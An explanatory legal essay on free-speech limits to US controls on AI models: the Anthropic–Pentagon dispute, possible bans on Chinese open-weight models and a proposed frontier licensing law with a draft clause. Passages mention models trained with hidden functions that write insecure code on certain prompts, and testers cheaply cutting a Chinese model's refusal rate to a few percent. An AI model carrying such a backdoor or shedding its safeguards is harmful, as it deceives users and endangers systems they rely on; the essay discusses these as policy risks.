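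The conflict is smaller for the February 27 orders, which the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing. Those orders are also the clearest examples of retaliation. The Pentagon conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and concern about military software does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. Lin judged all the measures together, as government lawyers agreed she should. If she had judged them separately, the § 3252 designation would have been the hardest to decide.

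The courts also disagree about procedure. Lin relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Under that decision, officials who label a company a security risk must normally warn it first and let it respond, unless they can show a particular need to act quickly. Lin found no such need. The 2018 act allows officials to delay notice for an urgent security reason, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the steps the Pentagon took afterwards. The Pentagon reconsidered the exclusion and reaffirmed it on June 3 (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

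### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that in its petition Anthropic cites the conflict with Lin's ruling and objects to "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility.

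The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests. If the court agrees, it will normally set aside the September judgment first, as the Ninth Circuit did with Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein*.

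The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her August ruling is a final decision on the claims, so the government would have to appeal it separately. A Ninth Circuit decision upholding her findings on motive would make Supreme Court review more likely, particularly if the September ruling also stood.

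### If the company had refused in silence

Suppose another developer receives the same demand from the Pentagon, refuses in one private email to permit autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and never mentions the matter in public. Government lawyers in California argued that a silent refusal like this one would have led to the same assessment of risk.

The claim is believable for the § 4713 exclusion but not for the February 27 orders. A military that considers a contract term essential has an obvious reason to keep out a supplier that rejects it, and to stop contractors from bringing the same product back in. But it is hard to imagine a president ordering every agency to drop a company over a private email about a contract, or a defence secretary forbidding contractors to buy its software for their own offices.

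The publicly silent company would have trouble proving that it engaged in protected speech, the first element of a retaliation claim, as well as proving motive. Lin counted Anthropic's private explanations to officials as protected speech, and in 1979 the Supreme Court protected a teacher who had complained privately to her principal. An email that gave moral reasons might therefore qualify, but a bare refusal of the term probably would not. Even if the email qualified, the company would have no angry posts or memo about the press to connect its words to the penalty.

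Anthropic could still win without the First Amendment. If Hegseth called it an adversary, it could argue that a supplier that insists on its contract terms is not one. If he told contractors not to do business with it, it could point out that he had no power to do so. It could also argue that it was entitled to notice before officials labelled it a security risk.

A free-speech claim would be strong in either court if a company accepted the Pentagon's term, criticised it in a newspaper and lost its contracts the next day, because no refusal would explain the loss. Anthropic's case is difficult because the company refused the term and criticised it in the same week.

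### What the case decides about controls on models

Neither ruling decides whether model weights or outputs are speech. The measures governed who could sell to the government and who could do business with those sellers. Officials did not stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public, publishing research or serving users abroad. The company needed no licence to reach its audience, so the courts had no reason to consider the rules on prior restraint.

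The September ruling would help the Commerce Department less than it helps the Pentagon. When Commerce sends a developer an export letter, it is regulating the developer's dealings with other people, and there is no contract term for the developer to refuse. A court would therefore have little reason to apply *Pickering*. But the government could adapt the argument by saying that it restricted a model because the developer refused a request to fix a dangerous flaw, not because of anything the developer had said. David Sacks gave roughly that account of the June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos.

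Lin's ruling would help a developer most if officials had left similar evidence of their motives. She distinguished an earlier 2026 Ninth Circuit decision in which federal employees' unions challenged an executive order. The government won that case because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and the hostile remarks appeared only in accompanying talking points. An export letter with a credible technical assessment and no insults would be much closer to that case. A developer that proved retaliation would still not have shown that the control itself was unconstitutional, and officials could impose it again for a proper reason.

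The D.C. Circuit ruled on one feature of the model itself, the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, and allowed the Pentagon to treat them as part of a security risk when deciding what to buy. It did not decide whether the government could order a developer to remove the same refusals from a model it sells to everyone. The developer could argue that such an order compels speech, and a court would then have to decide whether choosing what a model will not say is a form of expression.

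## Foreign models and the right to receive information

The government can also restrict AI models that come into the country. Many American companies now run Chinese open-weight models, and some members of Congress want to limit the practice. The Chinese developers generally have no First Amendment rights, so a challenge would have to come from the Americans who use their models.

### Lamont and the Peking Review

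In 1963 the Post Office held back a copy of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, an American publisher of pamphlets. A 1962 statute required postal officials to detain unsealed foreign mail that the government judged to be "communist political propaganda". They sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless he returned the card within 20 days to ask for delivery. Lamont sued instead of returning the card.

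In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lamont without dissent. Justice William Douglas relied on the narrow ground that people had to ask officials in writing for their own mail. He expected this to deter anyone with a sensitive job, such as a schoolteacher without tenure, from requesting mail the government had condemned. By the same reasoning, Congress would have trouble defending a rule that let Americans download a Chinese model only after registering with the Commerce Department. The rule would not ban the model, but an engineer with a security clearance might well forgo it to avoid being on the list.

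Justice William Brennan went further in a concurring opinion, reasoning that the First Amendment protects a right to receive publications because otherwise there would be a "barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* calls *Lamont* the first case to protect listeners independently of the speaker's rights.

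The independence of the listener's right from the speaker's matters when the speaker is abroad. Brennan said the case might have been troublesome if Lamont had relied on the rights of the magazine's publishers. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when they work closely with American organisations. Alibaba's office in Hangzhou therefore could not bring a free-speech claim against a ban on its Qwen models, though an American subsidiary might have one. A programmer in Ohio who wanted to use Qwen could rely on *Lamont* to challenge the ban.

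The programmer would not necessarily win. In 1972 the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak, because officials had given a legitimate reason. Courts defer to the government more on immigration than on most subjects, so *Lamont* is the closer precedent for a file. But the *Peking Review* had human authors, and a judge who agreed with Atkinson and colleagues would say that a model's answers have no speaker to hear.

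### The Berman Amendment and the 2020 bans

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block dealings with foreign countries and companies after declaring a national emergency. The Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988, bars him from using that power to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", even indirectly. Manire notes that another exception covers personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value".

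In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. Commerce then listed five kinds of business transaction with TikTok that it would prohibit. Together these would have effectively banned the app, according to the second opinion in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). The Justice Department argued that the government was regulating only dealings between businesses. According to Treasury & Risk's *In 11th Hour, Why a DC Judge Sided With TikTok Against Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols replied that the prohibitions at least indirectly regulated informational materials, because their purpose was to reduce the number of American users "to zero". He blocked the first prohibition on September 27, hours before it was due to take effect, and the others in December.

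Three people who made videos for TikTok sued separately. Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them an emergency order on September 26 but later granted an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021). She held that the government's reading ignored the word "indirectly", which Congress had inserted deliberately (ASIL Insights, 2021). In both cases TikTok's supporters won on the statute, so the judges did not need to rule on free speech.

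The WeChat plaintiffs, users in the United States who called the app a virtual public square for Chinese speakers, won on the First Amendment. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the security interest was significant, but found "scant" evidence that banning the app for all of its American users would serve it. WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020) puts the number of those users at about 19 million. Beeler pointed to narrower options, such as keeping WeChat off government devices.

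These were all preliminary rulings, and President Biden revoked both orders in 2021 before any appeals court had decided the merits. The Berman Amendment limits only the President, so Congress can pass its own ban, as it did with the 2024 law that the Supreme Court upheld in *TikTok v. Garland*.

The amendment could still protect Americans who use Chinese models, because Commerce's main power over foreign technology comes from Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which relies on IEEPA. Commerce used that power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Harvard Law Review notes that the order targets imports, so it was a poor basis for the June 2026 controls on Anthropic but is a natural one for controls on Chinese models.

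The government would argue that weights are a working part of a machine, like Kaspersky's software, and not informational materials. The TikTok rulings do not fully answer this argument, because they protected the films, pictures and comments that people exchanged on the app. But Commerce's 2025 export rule classed weights as "technology", which the department's regulations define as a kind of information. That classification would make it somewhat harder for the government to deny that imported weights are information. The exception for national security controls, which defeated Bernstein's argument under the same provision, applies only to exports.

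### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook* after a seven-month investigation. Its foreword compares Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because companies can alter a model, rename it and build it into other products.

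The chairmen studied three companies, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.
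- DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

The chairmen also report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times while another serves millions of customers from a single copy. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) had found in March that Qwen was already the largest family of models on Hugging Face, so there is little doubt that Chinese models are widely adopted.

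The chairmen's evidence of danger is more mixed. They cite an American developer's finding that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. This threat is serious, but American users don't cause it, since a hacker abroad can use Zhipu's model whether or not Airbnb runs Qwen. Zhipu is already on Commerce's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send to a company but not what they may download from it.

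The twelve recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from and systematic testing of Chinese models (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. None of these proposals would stop a private person from downloading a Chinese model. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) also treats the risks as serious but opposes a general ban.

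### Hidden functions, data and opinions

The government's strongest ground for restricting Chinese weights is that a model might contain a hidden function. A developer could train it to write sound code most of the time but leave a security hole when a prompt mentions a particular company. The harm would not depend on anyone reading or believing the model's output, so a court would probably treat a rule against such functions as content-neutral. War on the Rocks points out that AI software is hard to audit, which weakens the argument that inspection would work as well as a ban.

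The evidence so far gives reason to suspect sabotage but does not prove it. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. The cause could be sabotage or an accidental result of training a model to avoid those topics. A court that deferred to the government as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok* might not need to determine the cause.

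The risk of user data reaching China is a strong ground for restricting services hosted there, but a weak one for restricting model weights. In an order dated July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that DHS warned of apps that collect personal information and of servers in China, where officials have wide access to companies' systems. But when Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen model on American computers, Alibaba does not receive the guests' messages. DHS also said that the models themselves "may contain malware". That risk could justify scanning the files or running them on isolated machines.

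The government's weakest ground for restricting Chinese models is that they express the views of the Chinese Communist Party. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) listed this first among three categories of risk, complaining that the models "manipulate what they say". The complaint has a factual basis, since CNAS reports that five evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found "deep ideological alignment" with the party, as well as security flaws. But *Lamont* concerned official suspicion of a Chinese magazine's politics, and Americans may read Chinese propaganda. If Congress banned Qwen because of its answers about Taiwan, a court that recognised users' right to receive those answers would almost certainly strike the ban down.

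Congress could avoid some of this trouble by basing its case on tests for hidden functions. But it could not entirely erase the earlier record, and a challenger would quote the Airbnb letter as evidence of the real motive.

### Four restrictions, from safest to riskiest

A ban on federal use carries the least constitutional risk, because the government is choosing its own tools and its employees remain free to use the banned models at home. The government could probably even ban a model because it dislikes the opinions in the model's output, since an agency need not answer the public through a chatbot that repeats Beijing's positions. The DeepSeek order is such a ban, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that it does not apply to private businesses or individuals. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill that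 MeriTalk describes, would impose a similar ban on AI from other companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Agencies would still need exceptions, at least so that government testers could study the models.

A condition on federal contractors is nearly as safe if it covers only their work for the government, because the government, as a customer, can specify what goes into the products it buys. The risk rises if the condition also covers the contractor's other business. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal funds for fighting AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. A university with one defence contract could make a similar argument if the condition stopped its political scientists from studying censorship in Qwen. The chairmen's proposal is limited to contract work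 and includes a narrow waiver, so it mostly avoids this problem.

A ban in sensitive infrastructure is legally riskier, because the government would be regulating private companies that aren't its contractors. It could still defend a rule against letting a Chinese model operate a power station's controls, because that use involves little expression and a hidden function in the model could cut off a city's electricity. Much would depend on how Congress defined infrastructure. Federal agencies count communications as a critical sector, so a broad ban might stop a television station from using Qwen to translate Chinese news. A ban limited to high-risk functions, the chairmen's focus, is much easier to defend than one that covers every use of the models by an infrastructure company.

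A ban on any American downloading the weights would be by far the riskiest of the four. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would come close to such a ban by prohibiting imports of Chinese AI technology. Users could challenge a download ban even if a court held that weights are not speech. The government would reply that they can use American models instead. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a company drafting emails, but not at all for a researcher who wants to show how a Chinese model treats the Tiananmen Square massacre.

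The ban would also be poorly tailored to the danger. A student who runs Qwen on a laptop with no internet connection sends no data to China and does not threaten the power supply. American defenders could no longer examine the banned models for weaknesses, even though foreign attackers would still have copies. If the government justified the ban only by the risk of hidden functions, a deferential court might uphold it under intermediate scrutiny, but the government would need better evidence than it has published so far.

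Labels would burden users much less. In 1987 the Supreme Court let the government classify three Canadian films as "political propaganda" because anyone could still show and watch them. Congress could similarly require companies to disclose that a product contains a Chinese model, and the chairmen's proposals on tracing models would help companies do so. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would have the government promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Warnings cannot disable a hidden function, but they address the complaint that users may mistake a government's opinions for neutral ones.

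## A licensing law for frontier models, tested step by step

So far, officials have mostly controlled AI models with powers that Congress created for other purposes. Congress could instead pass a law for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of such a law on November 30, 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need the President's signature, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

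Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development but thinks companies need to slow down enough to build it safely. Suppose Congress enacted four of his measures and added a licence for publishing weights:

1. A developer must assess a model's risks each time it starts training the model or using it internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, must test the model.
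3. The government may block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
4. A developer must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. Nobody may publish the weights of a frontier model without a licence.

### Required reports and compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish a report does not stop anyone from speaking. But the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak, so courts review such laws as compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

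| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The required statement is not commercial speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| *Central Hudson* | The statement is commercial, such as information about a product for sale | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The statement is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

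Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court applied a lenient test and let Ohio require him to disclose that. Judges later applied the same test to cigarette warnings and to labels showing which country meat comes from.

The Court made the *Zauderer* test harder to use in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, even those that oppose abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

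The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based, has extended that reasoning. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The court suggested that California could make a company publish its existing policies. The same year it blocked a requirement that online services report the risks they posed to children, because businesses would have had to "opine on" those risks. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the services would have given these reports to the state in confidence.

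In March 2026, a federal judge in California considered Assembly Bill 2013, which requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that the state was trying to influence models' output by exposing their training data. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people choose between models, for example by showing whether a model had been trained on medical data.

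Bernal refused to block the law, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed, and in July the state defended the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit's November 9 ruling on climate reports may be a better guide to how judges would treat risk reports. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It paused requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies can largely measure their own emissions but have to predict their financial risk.

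Amodei's risk assessments would contain both measurements and predictions. A developer could report how many steps of a simulated network attack its model completed, or how long testers spent trying to bypass its safeguards. The government would have a good chance of defending a requirement to publish such facts, because customers can use them. It would have more trouble defending a requirement to assess alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Engineers disagree about how to measure it, so a company could object that the law forced it to take sides. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a related First Amendment problem in regulating the contents of documents that set out a model's values.

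The requirement is probably hardest to defend for models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, because California's defence depends on a model having customers. The government would have to argue instead that the assessments are ordinary safety records, like those of a chemical plant. The Ninth Circuit's decision on reports about risks to children makes that argument harder.

Congress could reduce the risk by requiring developers to publish the safety plans they follow. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular reports on a developer's "overall risk posture". That requirement would be easier to challenge because the reports call for more opinion.

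### Outside testing

Testing restrains speech very little, because a developer can say whatever it likes while outsiders examine its model. If the law did not make release depend on the result, a court would probably require only a rational basis. The government could compare the testers to bank examiners. Amodei also wants evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and Parekh notes that bank supervisors already work on site this way.

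A developer's best challenge would be that a test required before release is in effect a licence. If an agency could delay a release just by failing to schedule the test, the developer would have much the same complaint as Maryland's film distributors had about the state's censors. Setting a deadline for the agency would answer most of that complaint.

The law's weak point is probably what the agencies test for. Amodei's list covers biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. The last category is broad enough that an official could use it to test whether a model criticises a war. Congress could prevent this by naming the dangerous abilities in the statute.

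### The power to block training

Parekh describes the proposed power to block training as close to a "license to train", since the government could use it even without imminent danger. The power would restrain a company that is running its own computers and has not yet made anything for an audience. A court would probably apply the rational basis test, or intermediate scrutiny if it regarded the future model as a tool for speech. The government could argue that waiting until release is too late, because a model can do harm inside a laboratory and a thief can steal it from there.

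The developer would argue that "unacceptable risk" does not tell a company what it has to do, and that an official could use the phrase to stop a company whose politics he disliked. Amodei recognises the danger and asks for a "well-defined administrative process". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but thinks that the science of risk assessment is too undeveloped to avoid contested judgement calls. The developer could cite this to argue that the law gives officials the "boundless discretion" that the Supreme Court condemned in *Lakewood*. The government would reply that *Lakewood* concerned permits for newspaper racks, which are closely connected to expression in a way that data centres are not.

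Amodei would set thresholds for what a model can do, because these reward companies for improving safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap is easier to defend against a claim that it gives the agency too much discretion, since an inspector can count chips without judging anyone's work. The thresholds fit the danger better, but an agency that wants to stop a training run has to predict what the model will be able to do when training ends. A court might reasonably ask how often such predictions have been right.

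### The waiting period

Amodei wants the wait to prevent AI models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding. During the 60 to 90 days, a company could still study the new model and publish papers about it. The rule restrains only one internal use, so a court would probably review it leniently. The government could also argue that the wait is short and the same for everyone.

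Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, which assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Even so, a court applying intermediate scrutiny would probably accept a reasonable prediction of some delay. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. A challenger could offer that as a less restrictive alternative, but the government would not have to choose the least restrictive rule.

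A challenger's best argument is that the rule depends on the subject of a conversation. An engineer could ask the new model to fix the payroll software but not to suggest a better training method. The government would respond that it is regulating what the company builds with the model's output. That response is convincing when the model writes and runs the training code itself, but less so when the engineer only wants an explanation.

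The weak point is that Amodei has not yet said which uses should be forbidden. He acknowledges that companies have used models for years in routine development work, such as writing code to filter training data. His outline would also let an agency increase the wait substantially. If officials could do that for one company and not another, the fixed wait would become a licence that they could grant or refuse as they pleased.

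### The licence to publish weights

Under a licensing law for weights, a developer without a licence could not distribute them, and other people could not study or adapt them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct, because people do not use them to communicate. If a court agreed, the government would need only a rational basis for the law. Paradis, writing in *Lawfare*, would apply strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny seems most likely, because a judge can assume that the First Amendment applies, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*, and then apply the *O'Brien* test.

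The government would argue that nobody can recall weights once they are published. The developer would call the licence a prior restraint and look for missing standards, deadlines and court review in the law. Its factual argument could be stronger than its legal one. A Chinese open-weight model has already matched Claude Mythos 5 on some hacking tests, so refusing a licence might stop an American company from publishing a model no more dangerous than one anyone can already download.

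### Proposals for a safer law

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights are speech but thinks that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible. If Congress left the protections out and a court later decided that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole scheme after companies had spent years adapting to it. Protections would also be useful if weights are not speech, because officials could still use licensing decisions to punish a critic. The main drawback is that deadlines and a burden of proof might sometimes force the government to allow the release of a dangerous model.

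Mark and Scher would go further than a licence for weights. They consider "approval regulation", under which a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training it, publishing it or offering access to it. They borrow from the approval processes of three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then its production, the Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug in stages, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission both to build a reactor and to run it.

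The comparison supports checking a product at several points, but none of those agencies normally licenses something that people also use to read and write. Mark and Scher's reading of the case law needs some care, because they write that the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein* found object code unprotected, a question Judge Fletcher expressly declined to decide. Mark (2025) presents the research in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point for future work.

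Mark and Scher's warnings about administrative law are more useful to someone drafting a bill. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency could not easily base a licensing system on an old statute. Agencies also write rules slowly, while models improve within months. Mark and Scher recommend that the law state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the government owes fair procedure to anyone whose entitlement it takes away.

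They pair approval with a power to classify AI research, and take their example from physics. In 1940 scientists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, began withholding results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished finding was that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties wrongly, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. A single paper can therefore matter a great deal. But the physicists kept quiet by agreement, which raises no First Amendment problem. A law that forced AI researchers to do the same would probably have to meet the strict test for prior restraints.

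Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, defend California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 as a law that courts should uphold, rather than drafting their own. Under the bill, a developer that could not certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme abilities from its model, such as enabling biological weapons that cause mass casualties, would have had to take precautions against people using those abilities. They concede that a developer probably could not take adequate precautions once it had published the model's weights, so for a dangerous open-weight model this duty would have amounted to a ban.

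A bill like this regulates much less than a requirement that every frontier model be approved, because a developer with a harmless model only has to certify that it is harmless. It also specifies which harms matter. But the word "reasonably" gives the regulator a lot of discretion. If testers got a model to design a new pathogen, a court would want to know how dangerous the design was and whether the testers could have found it elsewhere.

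### Rules on use

Congress could also leave models alone and regulate what people do with them. Breaking into a computer network is already a crime, with or without AI. Prosecuting someone who used a model to break in does not stop a student from studying the same model, so such a law usually burdens speech much less than a licensing requirement does. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes the argument that rules on use let developers experiment without first getting a licence.

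The usual reply is that such rules do not work for published weights. A company that hosts a model can close an abuser's account, but Khawam points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The intruder may live in a country that will not arrest him, and the developer has no record of who downloaded the file. Punishment also does little for the victims of an attack that kills people. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would keep developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but thinks liability alone is not enough.

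The Carnegie Endowment adds that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, and cites the European Union's AI Act. Rules on use can also restrict speech more directly. For example, a law that forbade people to ask any model about explosives would be harder to defend than a licence based on what a model does in a test.

*Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on dri.es, takes a middle position based on drunk driving, where the law sets limits for drivers and also licenses bars. It supports blocking a release only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. These measures are often enough for hosted models, and a developer facing a shutdown could point to filters and account checks as narrower alternatives. For open weights, the government has the better argument, but only if the model can do something that people cannot do with the models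 they already have.

### A draft clause

A licence for weights that avoided the known faults might read as follows:

> 1. No one may publish the weights of a covered model without a licence. A covered model is one that, in a test the agency has published, carries out cyberattacks that no publicly available model can.
> 2. The agency must grant the licence within 30 days unless it asks a court to forbid publication. The agency must prove to the court that publication would probably cause serious physical or economic damage, and that no narrower measure would prevent that damage.
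> 3. The court must decide within 30 days of the request. If the agency or the court misses its deadline, the developer may publish.
> 4. The agency may not consider the developer's opinions or the political content of the model's answers.
> 5. An order forbidding publication ends after six months, or sooner if an equally capable model becomes publicly available. The agency may ask the court for another six months on new evidence.
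> 6. No one needs a licence to publish research, or to share weights with researchers who agree to keep them secure.

The clause covers only cyberattacks because a test for them can measure what a model does rather than what it teaches. Congress would do better to address help with pathogens in a separate section and expect courts to review that section more strictly. The comparison with public models follows the 2025 export rule on weights and keeps the government from restricting abilities that attackers already have. The deadlines and the burden of proof follow *Freedman*.

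The automatic permission to publish would probably be the hardest part to get through Congress. If a judge needed 40 days to understand the evidence, the developer could publish before the ruling, and nobody could take the weights back. Legislators might let the ban continue until the court ruled, but a developer could then wait months for a ruling, and the clause would have the same main fault as Maryland's film law.

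The government might also struggle to prove its case. Tests measure what a model can do, but the clause requires proof that publication would probably cause serious damage. A judge who followed *Brown* might find that the agency almost never had enough evidence, while one who followed *Humanitarian Law Project* might accept an official's prediction, and the burden of proof would then do little to protect developers.

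If a court accepted Paradis's view that language models are pure speech, the government would need more than good procedure to block even one release. It would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and perhaps Justice Stewart's demand for near certainty of irreparable damage.

The clause also could not protect a refusal that officials made for an improper reason. If the head of the agency had called the developer's chief executive a traitor on social media the day before the refusal, the developer could bring a retaliation claim, and the agency would have to show that it would have refused the licence anyway.
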